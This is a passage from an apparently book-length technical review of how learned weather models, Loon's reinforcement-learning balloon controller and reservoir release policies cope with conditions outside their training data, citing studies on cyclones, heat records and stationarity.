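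The good scores for 2049 may slightly overstate the skill of AIFS and GraphCast, because the simulation used a version of the IFS and both models had extra training on IFS data. Still, the test suggests that weather over a few days follows much the same rules in a warmer world, and that the networks have learned a good part of them. A drift of 0.04 K a day barely affects a one-day forecast, but it would ruin a climate simulation that runs for decades.

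Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, found a cold bias in forecasts for the present. For the winters from 2020 to 2025, FourCastNet's nine-day forecasts of land temperature were 0.45 K too low on average, and Pangu-Weather's were 0.07 K too low. Both models' forecasts resembled the temperatures of 15 to 20 years earlier. The hottest tenth of forecasts was 0.91 K too cold for FourCastNet and 0.34 K too cold for Pangu-Weather, while the coldest tenth had little bias.

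A pull towards the training climate would explain the missing heat, but it explains the averages less convincingly. Pangu-Weather's bias was larger after two days (0.26 K) than after nine, whereas a steady pull should make the bias grow. Rackow and colleagues also found that this model cools even in 1955, when the training climate was warmer than the actual one. The forecasts also started from American analyses, although the models had trained on ERA5, and this mismatch could account for part of the difference.

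ACE2, a learned climate model that receives the carbon dioxide level as an input, was 0.35 K too cold over land in winter when Landsberg and Barnes had it simulate 1996 to 2010, years left out of its training. This result is harder to dismiss because the training data included later years with more carbon dioxide, so the model did not have to extrapolate in that variable.

### A model that had never met a strong cyclone

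Climate averages change slowly, but a single storm can exceed any in the records. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied this by removing strong storms from the records. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the records don't contain one.

The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. The team removed every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly Category 3 and above, which was a quarter of the data. They trained FourCastNet from scratch on the rest and tested it on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that had fallen below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. For comparison, they also trained it on other versions of the data, five times on each version.

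| Training data | Forecasts for Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong storms removed from all tropical oceans | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Strong storms removed from one ocean only | Many storms in that ocean fell well below 970 hPa |

When a forecast began after a storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, the model trained without strong storms predicted that the storm would weaken. It forecast that Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023, would be a Category 3. Nothing in the output would have alerted a forecaster to the error. The usual tests wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because this model did as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks.

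The training data still included pressures below 988 hPa, from deep storms outside the tropics. These examples did not help the model with tropical cyclones at those pressures because the two kinds of storm get their energy differently. Storms outside the tropics draw on contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones run on the heat released by condensing water.

The models did much better in the ocean tests. They forecast strengthening for every test storm in the ocean whose strong storms had been removed from the training data. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the forecasts were about as good as those of the fully trained model. FourCastNet could therefore transfer a known process to a new place, but it couldn't extrapolate to a stronger version than any in its training data. Most everyday forecasts require only interpolation between similar past situations.

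The experiment created a coverage gap, in the sense used for other controllers, without changing the environment. It tested one fairly old model and one kind of storm. Sun and colleagues expect the result to hold for other learned models because those models are trained in a similar way, but they call this speculation.

### Rain in Dubai

In April 2024, a storm brought Dubai an average of 60 mm of rain in 12 hours across an area 100 km wide. The highest value for that area in GraphCast's training data was 33 mm. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that GraphCast and AIFS nevertheless predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead.

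Similar storms had brought as much rain or more to other places. The team therefore trained GraphCast further on altered data, in which no such storm outside Dubai produced more than 30 mm. The new forecast for Dubai fell to slightly over 30 mm, although the model still predicted the winds and pressure correctly. The team concludes that the original success came from transfer, which they call translocation, and sees no evidence of extrapolation.

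The first conclusion is well supported, because changing the rain elsewhere changed the forecast for Dubai. The experiment is weaker evidence about extrapolation. The cyclone experiment only withheld strong examples, but capping the rain also trains the model to predict no more than 30 mm for storms of this kind. This would lower the forecast of a model that could otherwise extrapolate.

GraphCast also underpredicted heavy rain that was within the range of its training data. For five storms with 90 to 100 mm of rain, it forecast only 30 to 60 mm, although the training data went up to 126 mm. This is partly because networks trained on squared error smooth out small, sharp features. A model that puts a band of heavy rain 50 km from its true position is penalised once for the missing rain and again for the rain in the wrong place, so a faint, wide band scores better.

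### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third learned model, Fuxi, with HRES. It counts a record whenever a place was hotter, colder or windier than it had been in that month in any year from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, but a single heatwave can account for thousands of them because each grid cell and time counts separately.

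Over the whole year, the learned models were mostly more accurate than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts. For record-breaking events alone, HRES had smaller errors at almost all lead times. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

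Testing only on days when a record occurred favours a model that predicts records too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested on days when the forecasts exceeded the record, and HRES still did better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison is unfair. A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one of them. Suppose the record is 38 °C, and tomorrow's high has a 30 per cent chance of being 40 °C and a 70 per cent chance of being 35 °C. The best forecast by squared error is the average, 36.5 °C, so a model that always gives the average never predicts a record, even if it is based on exactly the right probabilities. A simulation that picks one of the two outcomes with these probabilities predicts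 records as often as they occur.

This explains why the learned models predicted too few records, but not why their errors were larger. On days that reach 40 °C, the average is always 3.5 °C too low. The random simulation is exactly right 30 per cent of the time and 5 °C too low otherwise, so its root mean square error is √(0.7 × 25), or about 4.2 °C, which is worse than the average's. The smaller errors of HRES must therefore have another cause, such as its finer grid or a warm bias. In Wessel and colleagues' data, HRES was above the average of the physics-based ensemble for more than 80 per cent of the heat records, which would be very unlikely for a randomly chosen member.

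Their stronger evidence comes from comparing ensembles with other ensembles. They tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, against the IFS ensemble on heat in 2022. They also included a version of the IFS ensemble with a simple statistical correction based on its errors in 2018 and 2019. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

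| | IFS | Corrected IFS | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

These figures depend on which data the forecasts are checked against. ECMWF's operational analyses contain 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 are in both. The learned models lost much of their lead when checked against ERA5, and the IFS had better Brier scores for records at some lead times. The learned models did better again when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with improvements of 7 to 19 per cent.

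Zhang and colleagues had expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with unprecedented events, since they train on the same history. But the learned ensembles forecast heat in 2022 better than the physics-based ensemble did. A local record is an easier test than the cyclones removed from the training data, however. The temperature that broke London's record in July 2022 is ordinary in many other places, so transferring what the models had learned from those places may have been enough. Wessel and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a limit on extrapolation.

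### Where learned models lead on cyclones

Learned models are now clearly ahead of physics-based models at predicting tropical cyclone tracks. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for the storm's position than the IFS ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, while the IFS came closer. This may be partly because cyclone winds are too weak in ERA5, which both models were trained on.

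Google's developers addressed this in WeatherNext Cyclones by adding a database of observed cyclones to the training data. They report in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* that it predicts paths more than a day further ahead than the best global models with the same accuracy, and predicts intensity better than HAFS, a specialised physics-based model. The system has run live since June 2025, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it. The developers made the comparison themselves, but live forecasts are good evidence because nobody can adjust them after the storm.

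AI weather models may still predict rare cyclone movements poorly. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall in 2020–2024 but failed to predict sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023. Pangu-Weather is an older model that gives only one forecast, so the newest ensembles may do better.

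### Does only mechanism carry over?

Some researchers hold that only a model of the underlying mechanism can be trusted in new conditions. Zhang and colleagues argue that learned models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, while physical laws hold at any temperature. Sebastian Engelke, a co-author, says in a KIT press release (2026) that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable". The errors of HRES, a physics-based model, support him, since they hardly grew as cold records were broken by wider margins.

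But physics-based models also use approximate formulas, tuned to known conditions, to represent clouds and turbulence, which are smaller than the models' grid cells. The IFS ensemble, which is physics-based, forecast temperatures that were too low for many of the heat records of 2022. A correction learned from two earlier years of data removed most of those misses.

It is also hard to tell how much of the physics a learned model has captured. In a real cyclone, the pressure difference balances the forces on the rotating air. FourCastNet's storms violated this balance near the centre, even when the model had trained on all the data and forecast the storms' strength fairly well. But according to Chalumeau and colleagues, the newest models reproduce the link between wind and pressure once their general tendency to make storms too weak is corrected for.

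Hybrid models try to combine the physics-based and learned approaches. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) presents NeuralGCM, which solves the equations for large-scale air movement and uses a neural network for small-scale processes such as clouds, with the two parts trained together. The paper reports forecasts about as good as those of leading learned and physics-based models, and simulations that follow global temperature over several decades when given the observed sea temperatures. The version published in *Nature* in 2024 adds that the model does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates.

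Hybrid models are still limited because their networks learn small-scale processes from past data. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) tested 336 networks for hybrid climate models on seasons they had not trained on, and their errors grew systematically as the test data differed more from the training data. Sun and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that hybrids can forecast unseen cyclones.

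Physics may help more in choosing the network's inputs. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, so in a hotter climate absolute humidity rises above anything in the training data. Relative humidity, which is water vapour as a share of the maximum the air can hold, mostly stays between 0 and 100 per cent, so a network that receives it may only have to interpolate. *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering and evaluation* (2025) examines this substitution for a network that represents rising air inside a climate model. Adding extreme storms from physics-based simulations to the training data also turns extrapolation into interpolation, as long as the simulated storms are realistic.

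### A theorem about robust agents

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a mathematical version of the claim that robustness requires knowledge of mechanisms. They show that an agent with low regret under a wide enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Regret is the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best achievable one. A causal model describes which variables directly affect which others, and how strongly, so it also predicts what happens if someone changes one of them.

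The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. In the earlier dam example, holding the water is worth 10 − 100*p*, where *p* is the probability of a flood, and releasing it is worth 0. If something upstream prevents any flood with probability *q*, holding is worth 10 − 100*p*(1 − *q*). If a perfect agent switches from releasing to holding when *q* reaches 0.5, *p*(1 − *q*) must equal 0.10 at that point, so *p* is 0.20. Repeating this with heavier rain or a jammed river gauge shows that rain changes the probability of a flood and the gauge doesn't. A nearly perfect agent switches slightly too early or too late, so the recovered model is slightly wrong.

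The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The shifts include interventions on every variable that matters for the reward, as well as random mixtures of them.
- The agent may use a different policy for each shift. The theorem does not explain how it would notice the shift.
- No single decision is best under all shifts. Otherwise an agent could always make that decision without knowing anything.
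- The decision doesn't alter the other variables that affect the reward. This fits a heat warning, which leaves the weather as it is, but not a sepsis treatment, which changes the patient's condition.
- The environment is not one of the rare cases in which separate effects cancel exactly.

No weather model has shown low regret over such a wide set of shifts, so the theorem does not imply that WeatherNext 2 contains a causal model of the atmosphere. Nor does it imply that training on records produces one, because it assumes an agent that already performs well and establishes what that agent must have learned.

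Records alone often can't show what causes what. A barometer falls before a storm, and a sailor's logbook would fit two explanations equally well. Low air pressure could cause both the falling needle and the storm, or the falling needle could cause the storm. These explanations predict different outcomes only if someone jams the needle, and the logbook has no record of that. An agent that has to cope with a jammed needle needs an experiment or some knowledge of physics to choose between them. The order of events doesn't help, because the needle moves before the storm under both explanations.

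## Balloons steered by a policy trained on past winds

A balloon drifts with the air around it and doesn't change the wind. A computer can therefore use ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, to calculate where any series of climbs and descents would have taken a balloon. Loon, a sister company of Google, trained a flight controller on flights simulated this way.

Loon's balloons carried mobile phone equipment about 20 km up to serve regions with poor coverage. A balloon could pump air in to sink or let air out to rise, but only the wind could move it sideways. To stay near a ground station, it had to find an altitude where the wind blew toward the station, then another when the first wind had carried it too far. Loon measured success as the share of time a balloon spent within 50 km of its station. The pump ran on solar power by day and batteries at night, so a balloon that changed altitude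 too much in the evening could run out of power before dawn.

The controller could measure the wind only where the balloon was. For every other altitude it relied on forecasts, which were often wrong. Its observations therefore lacked some of the information relevant to the next decision, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process requires all of it.

### Many simulated days from one recorded day

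Google later released a public version of the simulator, which Greaves and Castro (2022) describe in *The Balloon Learning Environment*. A simulated flight goes through these steps:

1. The simulator produces winds for some place and date, which serve as the forecast. In the public version, a neural network trained on historical winds generates them.
2. It adds random noise to the forecast, and the result is the wind that actually moves the balloon.
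3. Every three minutes, the policy chooses whether to rise, sink or stay, and the simulator calculates the new position and battery level.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy according to the reward, which is highest within 50 km of the station and falls with distance beyond that.

With *W*₀ as the forecast and *b* as the noise, the true wind is

*W* = *W*₀ + *b*

Each new draw of *b* turns the same recorded day into a different plausible day. In the independent commentary *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, Osprey explains that the Loon team used such noise to fill gaps in the sparse wind data. Without the noise, forecasts in the simulator would always be right, and a policy could learn to rely on them completely.

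The noise has to vary smoothly over space and time, as real forecast errors do. Suppose the forecast is typically wrong by 3 metres per second. If a new, independent error were drawn every three minutes, the errors would mostly cancel out, and after 12 hours the balloon would typically be about 8 km from its predicted position. If the same error lasted all 12 hours, the balloon would be 130 km away. A policy trained only on errors that change every few minutes would be badly prepared for errors that last for hours.

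### Uncertainty as an input

Loon's controller received an estimate of the wind at each altitude and a measure of how uncertain that estimate was. Both came from a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a quantity at unmeasured points from nearby measurements and gives less weight to measurements farther away.

Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation *σ* of 5 m/s, and the balloon's measurements show that the forecast at its own altitude is 4 m/s too low. If errors at another altitude have a correlation *ρ* with errors at the balloon's altitude, the method raises the estimate for the other altitude by 4*ρ* m/s and gives it a standard deviation of *σ*√(1 − *ρ*²). For a nearby altitude with *ρ* = 0.8, the estimate rises by 3.2 m/s and its standard deviation falls from 5 to 3 m/s. For a distant one with *ρ* = 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.4 m/s and its standard deviation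 hardly changes.

The uncertainty can change which altitude is the better choice. Suppose the estimated wind at each of two altitudes is 3 metres per second towards the station, with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second at the first and 6 at the second. If the errors are normally distributed, the wind at the first altitude almost certainly blows towards the station, while the wind at the second has a 31 per cent chance of blowing away from it. A policy that receives only the estimates can't distinguish the two altitudes. One that also receives the uncertainties can choose the first, or try the second when it has time and battery power to spare.

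The idea wasn't new to Loon. StationSeeker, the hand-written controller that the learned one replaced, gave each altitude a score of roughly

(1 − *C*) × *k* + *C* × *G*

where *C* is the confidence in the wind estimate, *G* is how useful that wind would be, and *k* is a constant that rewards exploration. Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues (2021), in *Loon Library*, the company's technical record, describe the rule and its many later adjustments. With *k* = 0.5, an altitude known to have a usefulness of 0.6 scores 0.6, and an unexplored one scores 0.5, so the balloon stays with the wind it knows. The learned policy had to work out such trade-offs for itself, over long stretches of simulated flight.

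The uncertainty measure can itself become outdated, because its settings are based on past forecast errors. If forecasts got worse, or if a weather service switched to a learned model with different errors, the policy would receive error margins that were too narrow.

### Learning the spread of returns

Loon used distributional Q-learning, which learns how the possible total rewards after each action are spread, whereas ordinary Q-learning learns only their average. Suppose staying put reliably gives 10 more hours in range, while climbing gives either 4 or 18 with equal probability. Ordinary Q-learning would store only the averages, 10 and 11, but the distributional version would also store that climbing could give either 4 or 18 hours.

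It does this by estimating quantiles. To learn the 90 per cent quantile, the algorithm applies a penalty of 0.9 for each hour a guess is too low and 0.1 for each hour it is too high. The average penalty is smallest when the guess is the value that one outcome in ten exceeds. Other quantiles use other pairs of penalties.

Learning the whole spread of outcomes doesn't automatically make a controller cautious. In the standard version of the algorithm, the policy still picks the action with the highest average, so it would climb. Designers usually have the network learn the spread because it then tends to learn better from the same experience.

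### The flights over Peru and the Pacific

*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes a July 2019 test in which Loon flew a balloon with an early learned controller over Peru and a balloon with StationSeeker nearby. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and had helped write StationSeeker. The learned controller consistently kept its balloon closer to the target. With only one balloon per controller, the test was mainly a check that a policy trained in simulation could fly at all.

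The main test lasted 39 days over the equatorial Pacific, where Loon knew StationSeeker already performed very well. A newer version, Perciatelli44, steered a group of balloons for a total of nearly 3,000 hours and was again compared with StationSeeker. Perciatelli44 kept its balloons in range more often and used less power. StationSeeker tended to head straight for the station, overshoot and turn back, while Perciatelli44 moved its balloons less and let them drift anywhere inside the circle.

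Candido gives no percentages for this trial. AI Business quotes averages from the scientific paper of 40.5 per cent of time in range for StationSeeker and 55.1 per cent for the learned controller, a difference of 3.5 hours a day. The article doesn't say whether these averages come from flights. They are probably simulation results, since 40.5 per cent would be a poor score at a site where StationSeeker did so well.

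Three thousand hours is about 125 days of flying, with three balloons in the air at a time. Balloons near the same station on the same day meet much the same winds, so the trial contains far fewer than 125 independent tests. Because the trial compared two complete controllers, it also can't show how much of the improvement came from the noise, the uncertainty input or the learning algorithm.

### Limits around the learned policy

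Loon put a safety layer around the network, according to Candido, and the public simulator includes a simple example of one. When the battery falls below 2.5 per cent, the simulator blocks the pump until the charge is back above 5 per cent, whatever the policy outputs.

Alexander and colleagues report that the balloons flew under more limits in commercial operation. Software regularly estimated each balloon's chance of drifting into forbidden airspace. If the chance was too high, another controller took over as a simple fallback and steered the balloon to where its chance of entering such airspace after 12 hours was below 10 per cent. The software also treated large storms as forbidden zones and required balloons to stay well above the clouds. Flight engineers supervised the fleet day and night.

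These limits were valuable because they didn't depend on what the network had learned, but they still relied on wind forecasts. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that a balloon could enter a forbidden zone when forecasts were poor. A change that made forecasts less reliable would have weakened both the policy and its safeguards. Loon's good record in avoiding such zones is therefore stronger evidence about the whole system, including its staff, than about the policy alone.

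### Training over varied environments

Adding noise to recorded winds is an example of a general method called domain randomisation. Instead of training in one simulated environment, the designer draws a new environment *e* from a distribution *D* for each episode and searches for the policy with the highest average value:

maximise E[ *J*ₑ(*π*) ], with *e* drawn from *D*

The designer might vary the wind, the weight of a robot's arm or the delay of a network connection. If the real environment resembles some of those in *D*, the policy has in effect been trained for it. The training gives no assurance that the policy will work outside *D*, no matter how many simulated hours it included.

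A controller may also be unreliable in environments inside *D*, because the average depends on how often each environment occurs. For example, 95 per cent of simulated days might have ordinary winds and 5 per cent a rare pattern.

| | Ordinary days | Rare pattern | Average in training | Average if half the days are rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60% in range | 10% | 57.5% | 35% |
| Policy B | 57% in range | 45% | 56.4% | 51% |

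Training selects A, although B would do much better if the rare pattern became common. Worst-case optimisation would select B because it ignores how often each pattern occurs.

Wider variation also has a drawback when a policy's inputs don't show which environment it is in. The policy then has to compromise between all the possible environments, and the more they differ, the worse the compromise. Loon's wind measurements matter so much because they reveal the environment, so the policy can act differently in each one.

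### Reading the wind instead of following a schedule

Suppose the records show a wind towards the west at 17 km and one towards the east at 19 km. A fixed schedule could send the balloon down to 17 km when it is east of the station and up to 19 km when it is west. Another policy could choose whichever altitude currently has a wind towards the station. In the recorded winds, the two policies do equally well.

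If the two winds swap, the fixed schedule pushes the balloon further from the station, whichever side it is on. At 20 km/h, a balloon that starts above the station leaves the circle in two and a half hours. The policy that reads the wind picks the other altitude. The swap is concept drift for the schedule but at most a covariate shift for this policy, much as a slower connection was for Fugu.

This advantage ends when no useful wind is left. If the air at every reachable altitude moves east at 20 km/h, the balloon will leave the circle under any policy. Reading the wind also doesn't reveal changes in the balloon itself. If the pump wears out and the balloon sinks more slowly than it did in the simulator, the policy may keep choosing altitudes that the balloon reaches too late. A neural network may also respond badly to a wind far stronger than any in its training data, even if the sensor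 measures that wind perfectly.

### How much the case proves

In the 2020 *Nature* paper *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues report that they used the controller at several locations around the world and that it is "robust to the natural diversity in stratospheric winds". Loon's later use of the controller in normal operations supports this, as Candido says it improved performance on almost every measure. But coping with winds that vary between places and days doesn't show that the controller would cope with a lasting change, and the Pacific trial was too short to test that.

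As opposing currents slowly descend through the stratosphere above the equator, the wind there switches direction about every 14 months. ERA5 covers more than 30 years, or about a dozen full cycles, so a policy could be trained on both phases in simulation. But the controlled trial lasted only 39 days, less than a tenth of one phase. Osprey says that unusual disturbances from higher latitudes probably made station-keeping easier during the flights, and that the system might struggle elsewhere.

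The later commercial flights don't fill this gap, because Loon kept releasing new controllers and only 22 months passed between the first test over Peru and the company's last flight in May 2021. Puffer's frozen model was tested for almost twice as long. Loon closed because building a profitable business had proved slower and riskier than it had hoped, so the closure isn't evidence against the controller, but it ended the chance to see how the same policy would fly five or ten years later.

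Other researchers have mostly had to rely on simulation. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that Brown and colleagues simulated balloons in ERA5 winds and found that success rates differed significantly between seasons and regions. They planned the routes with a search instead of a learned policy, so the differences probably reflect which winds were available. A good result in one place and season is therefore weak evidence about another, even for a skilful controller. *Identifying Optimal Launch Sites of High-Altitude Latex-Balloons using Bayesian Optimisation* (2024) calls how to model wind uncertainty an open question and says this uncertainty can leave a large gap between simulation and reality.

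### A planner with the same information

The *Nature* paper attributes the learned controller's flexibility to "reacting to its environment instead of imposing a model upon it", and its abstract rules out conventional control techniques for this task. Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, tested that view by building a planner that uses a model. Every 72 minutes, the planner searches for the best series of moves over the next 12 hours. It uses equations for the balloon's motion and the same corrected wind estimates that Perciatelli44 receives. They ran both controllers on 10,000 simulated two-day flights.

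| | Perciatelli44 | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Time within 50 km | 31.8% | 39.4% |
| Battery safety violations per flight | 22.1 | 8.7 |
| Computing time per step | 0.001 s | 0.13 s |

The comparison gives the planner some advantage, because its equations matched the public simulator's exactly, while Perciatelli44 was trained in Loon's own simulator. But the planner still won with much cruder equations, so the exact match can't be the main reason it won. It also did better with wind estimates corrected by the balloon's own measurements than with the full forecast for other places and times. Much of the ability to cope with wrong forecasts therefore seems to come from measuring the wind and correcting the estimates, which both a planner and a learned policy can do.

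The learned controller, Perciatelli44, did better than the planner when forecasts were very poor. Pasetsky and colleagues multiplied the noise in the simulated winds and found this advantage beyond about three times the normal level. The planner treats its wind estimate as certain, so it makes detailed plans for winds that don't exist. Perciatelli44 may have done better because its software caps very high wind speeds before they reach the network, which keeps the inputs within a familiar range. Pasetsky and colleagues don't know whether its training included winds that strong, so the result may be due more to the cap than to the randomised training.

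## Dam operation in a changing climate

Loon's balloon controller was in service for less than two years, while a dam often operates for more than fifty. Engineers can test any release rule on recorded inflows, but the climate may change considerably during the dam's working life, and those records would then no longer represent the river.

### From inflow records to release rules

A reservoir is best kept full for irrigation and power but empty for catching floods. Folsom Reservoir in California can hold 1.19 cubic kilometres of water, but its flood rule can require operators to keep about 60 per cent of that capacity empty in the wet season (Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi, 2024, *Fill-and-Spill*). California's flood rules are fixed seasonal curves, which reflect the timing and size of past floods (Taylor, Brodeur and colleagues, *Variability, Attributes, and Drivers of Optimal Forecast-Informed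 Reservoir Operating Policies*).

To improve on such curves, engineers simulate the reservoir with a simple balance:

next storage = storage + inflow − evaporation − release − spill

They then search for the best release at each storage level and time of year. The classic method is dynamic programming, which Kergus, Formentin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-based hierarchical control of water reservoir systems*, describe for the Hoa Binh reservoir in Vietnam. The policy there has to produce electricity and protect Hanoi from floods. The calculation starts at the end of the period and works backwards:

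*H*ₜ(*s*) = minᵤ E[ *G*(*s*, *u*, *q*) + *H*ₜ₊₁(*s′*) ]

*H*ₜ(*s*) is the lowest expected future cost at time *t* with storage *s*. *G* is the immediate cost of choosing release *u* when the inflow turns out to be *q*, and *s′* is the resulting storage. E is the average over possible inflows, whose probabilities come from the records. For Hoa Binh, the records cover 1962 to 1969, which included wet, normal and dry years.

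Dynamic programming becomes impractical for large systems. One reservoir with 100 storage levels has 100 states for each date, but three such reservoirs together have a million. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem by training a neural network on simulated experience instead of filling in a table with an entry for every state. Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi tested four such algorithms on Folsom and called two types, TD3 and SAC, robust. Their inflow data run from 1955 to 2020, so the result describes performance in the climate of those years.

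In *Efficient Reservoir Management through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and colleagues (2020) trained policies for India's Bansagar dam on data from 2012 to 2018 and tested them on 2019. The state was the water level and the rainfall of recent days, and the reward combined crops, electricity and flood damage. TD3 and another algorithm, DDPG, beat a human-made rule, but SAC failed to learn. The rule was easy to beat because it followed a fixed schedule from November to June and otherwise released whatever flowed in. Testing on a single year also gives little evidence of how the policies would handle rare floods.

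One DDPG policy trained on the raw inflow record did poorly in the test, although policies trained on modelled inflows did well. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first policy had overfitted to the details of the years in that record.

### The dispute over stationarity

Averaging over recorded inflows makes sense if the river is stationary, meaning that the distribution of its flows stays the same. In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) defend a 2008 *Science* article's claim that human-caused climate change has made this assumption no longer useful for water planning. Warming changes snowfall, evaporation and the amount of water that air can hold. Engineers had long adjusted for local changes, such as a growing city, by studying similar rivers elsewhere, but they have no such comparison for a global change.

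Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, reply that stationarity is "immortal". They point out that a stationary river can still vary a great deal, because only the distribution of its flow has to stay constant. A non-stationary model must specify how that distribution changes with time, which takes extra parameters. A correct model gives less biased estimates, but they vary more from sample to sample. If the model relies on bad climate projections, both bias and variance increase.

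The extra variance can be large when records are short. Suppose an engineer has 40 independent years of inflow data and wants to estimate the average inflow 20 years from now. Extending a straight-line trend gives a standard error about 3.6 times that of the plain average. The trend is the better choice only if the true average moves by more than about half the standard deviation of a single year's inflow by then.

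In *Stationarity is undead*, Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) re-examined three American rivers and reached a similar conclusion. They recommend a stationary model with a realistic estimate of its uncertainty when nobody knows what form a change will take. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* adds that long records contain many local trends that don't continue in one direction.

Milly and colleagues accept that runs of wet or dry years can make a real trend almost impossible to prove from river data. They see this as a reason to worry about missing a trend that exists. They would estimate the trend from climate theory, models and expert judgement as well as from the records. They also note that some critics would keep a stationary model but give it more uncertainty for the future. Such a model is non-stationary by definition, because its distribution changes over time.

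This last point seems right, and it makes the practical disagreement smaller than the titles suggest. Both sides think dam operators should prepare for a wider range of floods than the records alone imply. They still disagree about how much climate models should determine that range. Milly and colleagues conceded in 2015 that hydrologists had not found a suitable replacement for stationarity.

### Old rules in future climates

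A more direct test is to run existing rules on simulated future inflows. *Value of adaptive water resources management under climatic variability and change* (Georgakakos et al., 2011) compared two policies for northern California on one historical and one future dataset. The current policy, which suited the historical climate, could not meet the needs for water, energy and environmental flows during future droughts. An adaptive policy performed about equally well in both climates. The study used only one future scenario, so it shows that old rules can fail but not how likely they are to fail.

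Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021), in *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness*, used 97 scenarios from 31 climate models for three large reservoirs in the same region, Shasta, Oroville and Folsom. By the end of the century, annual streamflow ranged from about half to one and a half times its historical level. Snowpack, which acts as an additional reservoir that releases its water in spring, shrank in every scenario.

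The team calculated a "baseline regret" for each scenario, using the years 2070 to 2100. This measures how much better operators could do than under today's rules if they could foresee that future. The policies had five goals: flood control, stored water, deliveries to users, flows through the river delta and electricity. To combine them, the team used hypervolume, the volume between today's results and the best achievable ones. With two goals, if foresight could add 10 units of water and 4 of electricity, the area would be 40. A policy that added 5 and 2 would cover an area of 10, so its score would be 0.25. The measure is useful for comparing policies, but it doesn't convert into a percentage of water or money lost.

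The team divided the scenarios into three groups and split each at random for training and testing:

| Group | For training | For testing |
|---|---|---|
| High regret | 13 | 12 |
| Low regret, wetter | 17 | 16 |
| Low regret, drier | 20 | 19 |

Across all 47 test scenarios, policies trained on the 13 high-regret scenarios performed better than those trained on the 37 low-regret ones and no worse than those trained on all 50. Adding unsuitable training scenarios could make policies worse, as the drier low-regret scenarios did in the wetter tests.

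Training on a low-regret future improves a policy less because today's rules are already close to the best ones for that future. Cohen and colleagues suggest that high-regret scenarios also vary more from year to year. Policies trained on high-regret scenarios held back more water early in the irrigation season. The policies the team examined most closely also relied on cautious inflow forecasts and could begin refilling the reservoirs earlier in the year.

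These results are better evidence about how to choose training scenarios than about how well a given policy would perform. Before comparing the training sets, the team discarded every policy that failed to beat today's rules in all the test scenarios. A real operator can't do this without knowing future conditions. The training scenarios also share climate models with the test scenarios, as the team acknowledges, so the test is easier than a fully independent one.

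### Planning for the worst probabilities

Cohen and colleagues searched for policies with the best average results over the training scenarios, much as randomised training did for the balloons. A robust Markov decision process instead values each action by its result under the worst transition probabilities in the uncertainty set *U*:

*V*(*s*) = maxₐ min_{*P* ∈ *U*(*s*, *a*)} Σ *P*(*s′*) [ *r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *γV*(*s′*) ]

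The sum runs over the possible next states *s′*. The reward *r* depends on the next state because the operator learns whether a flood has come only after choosing an action.

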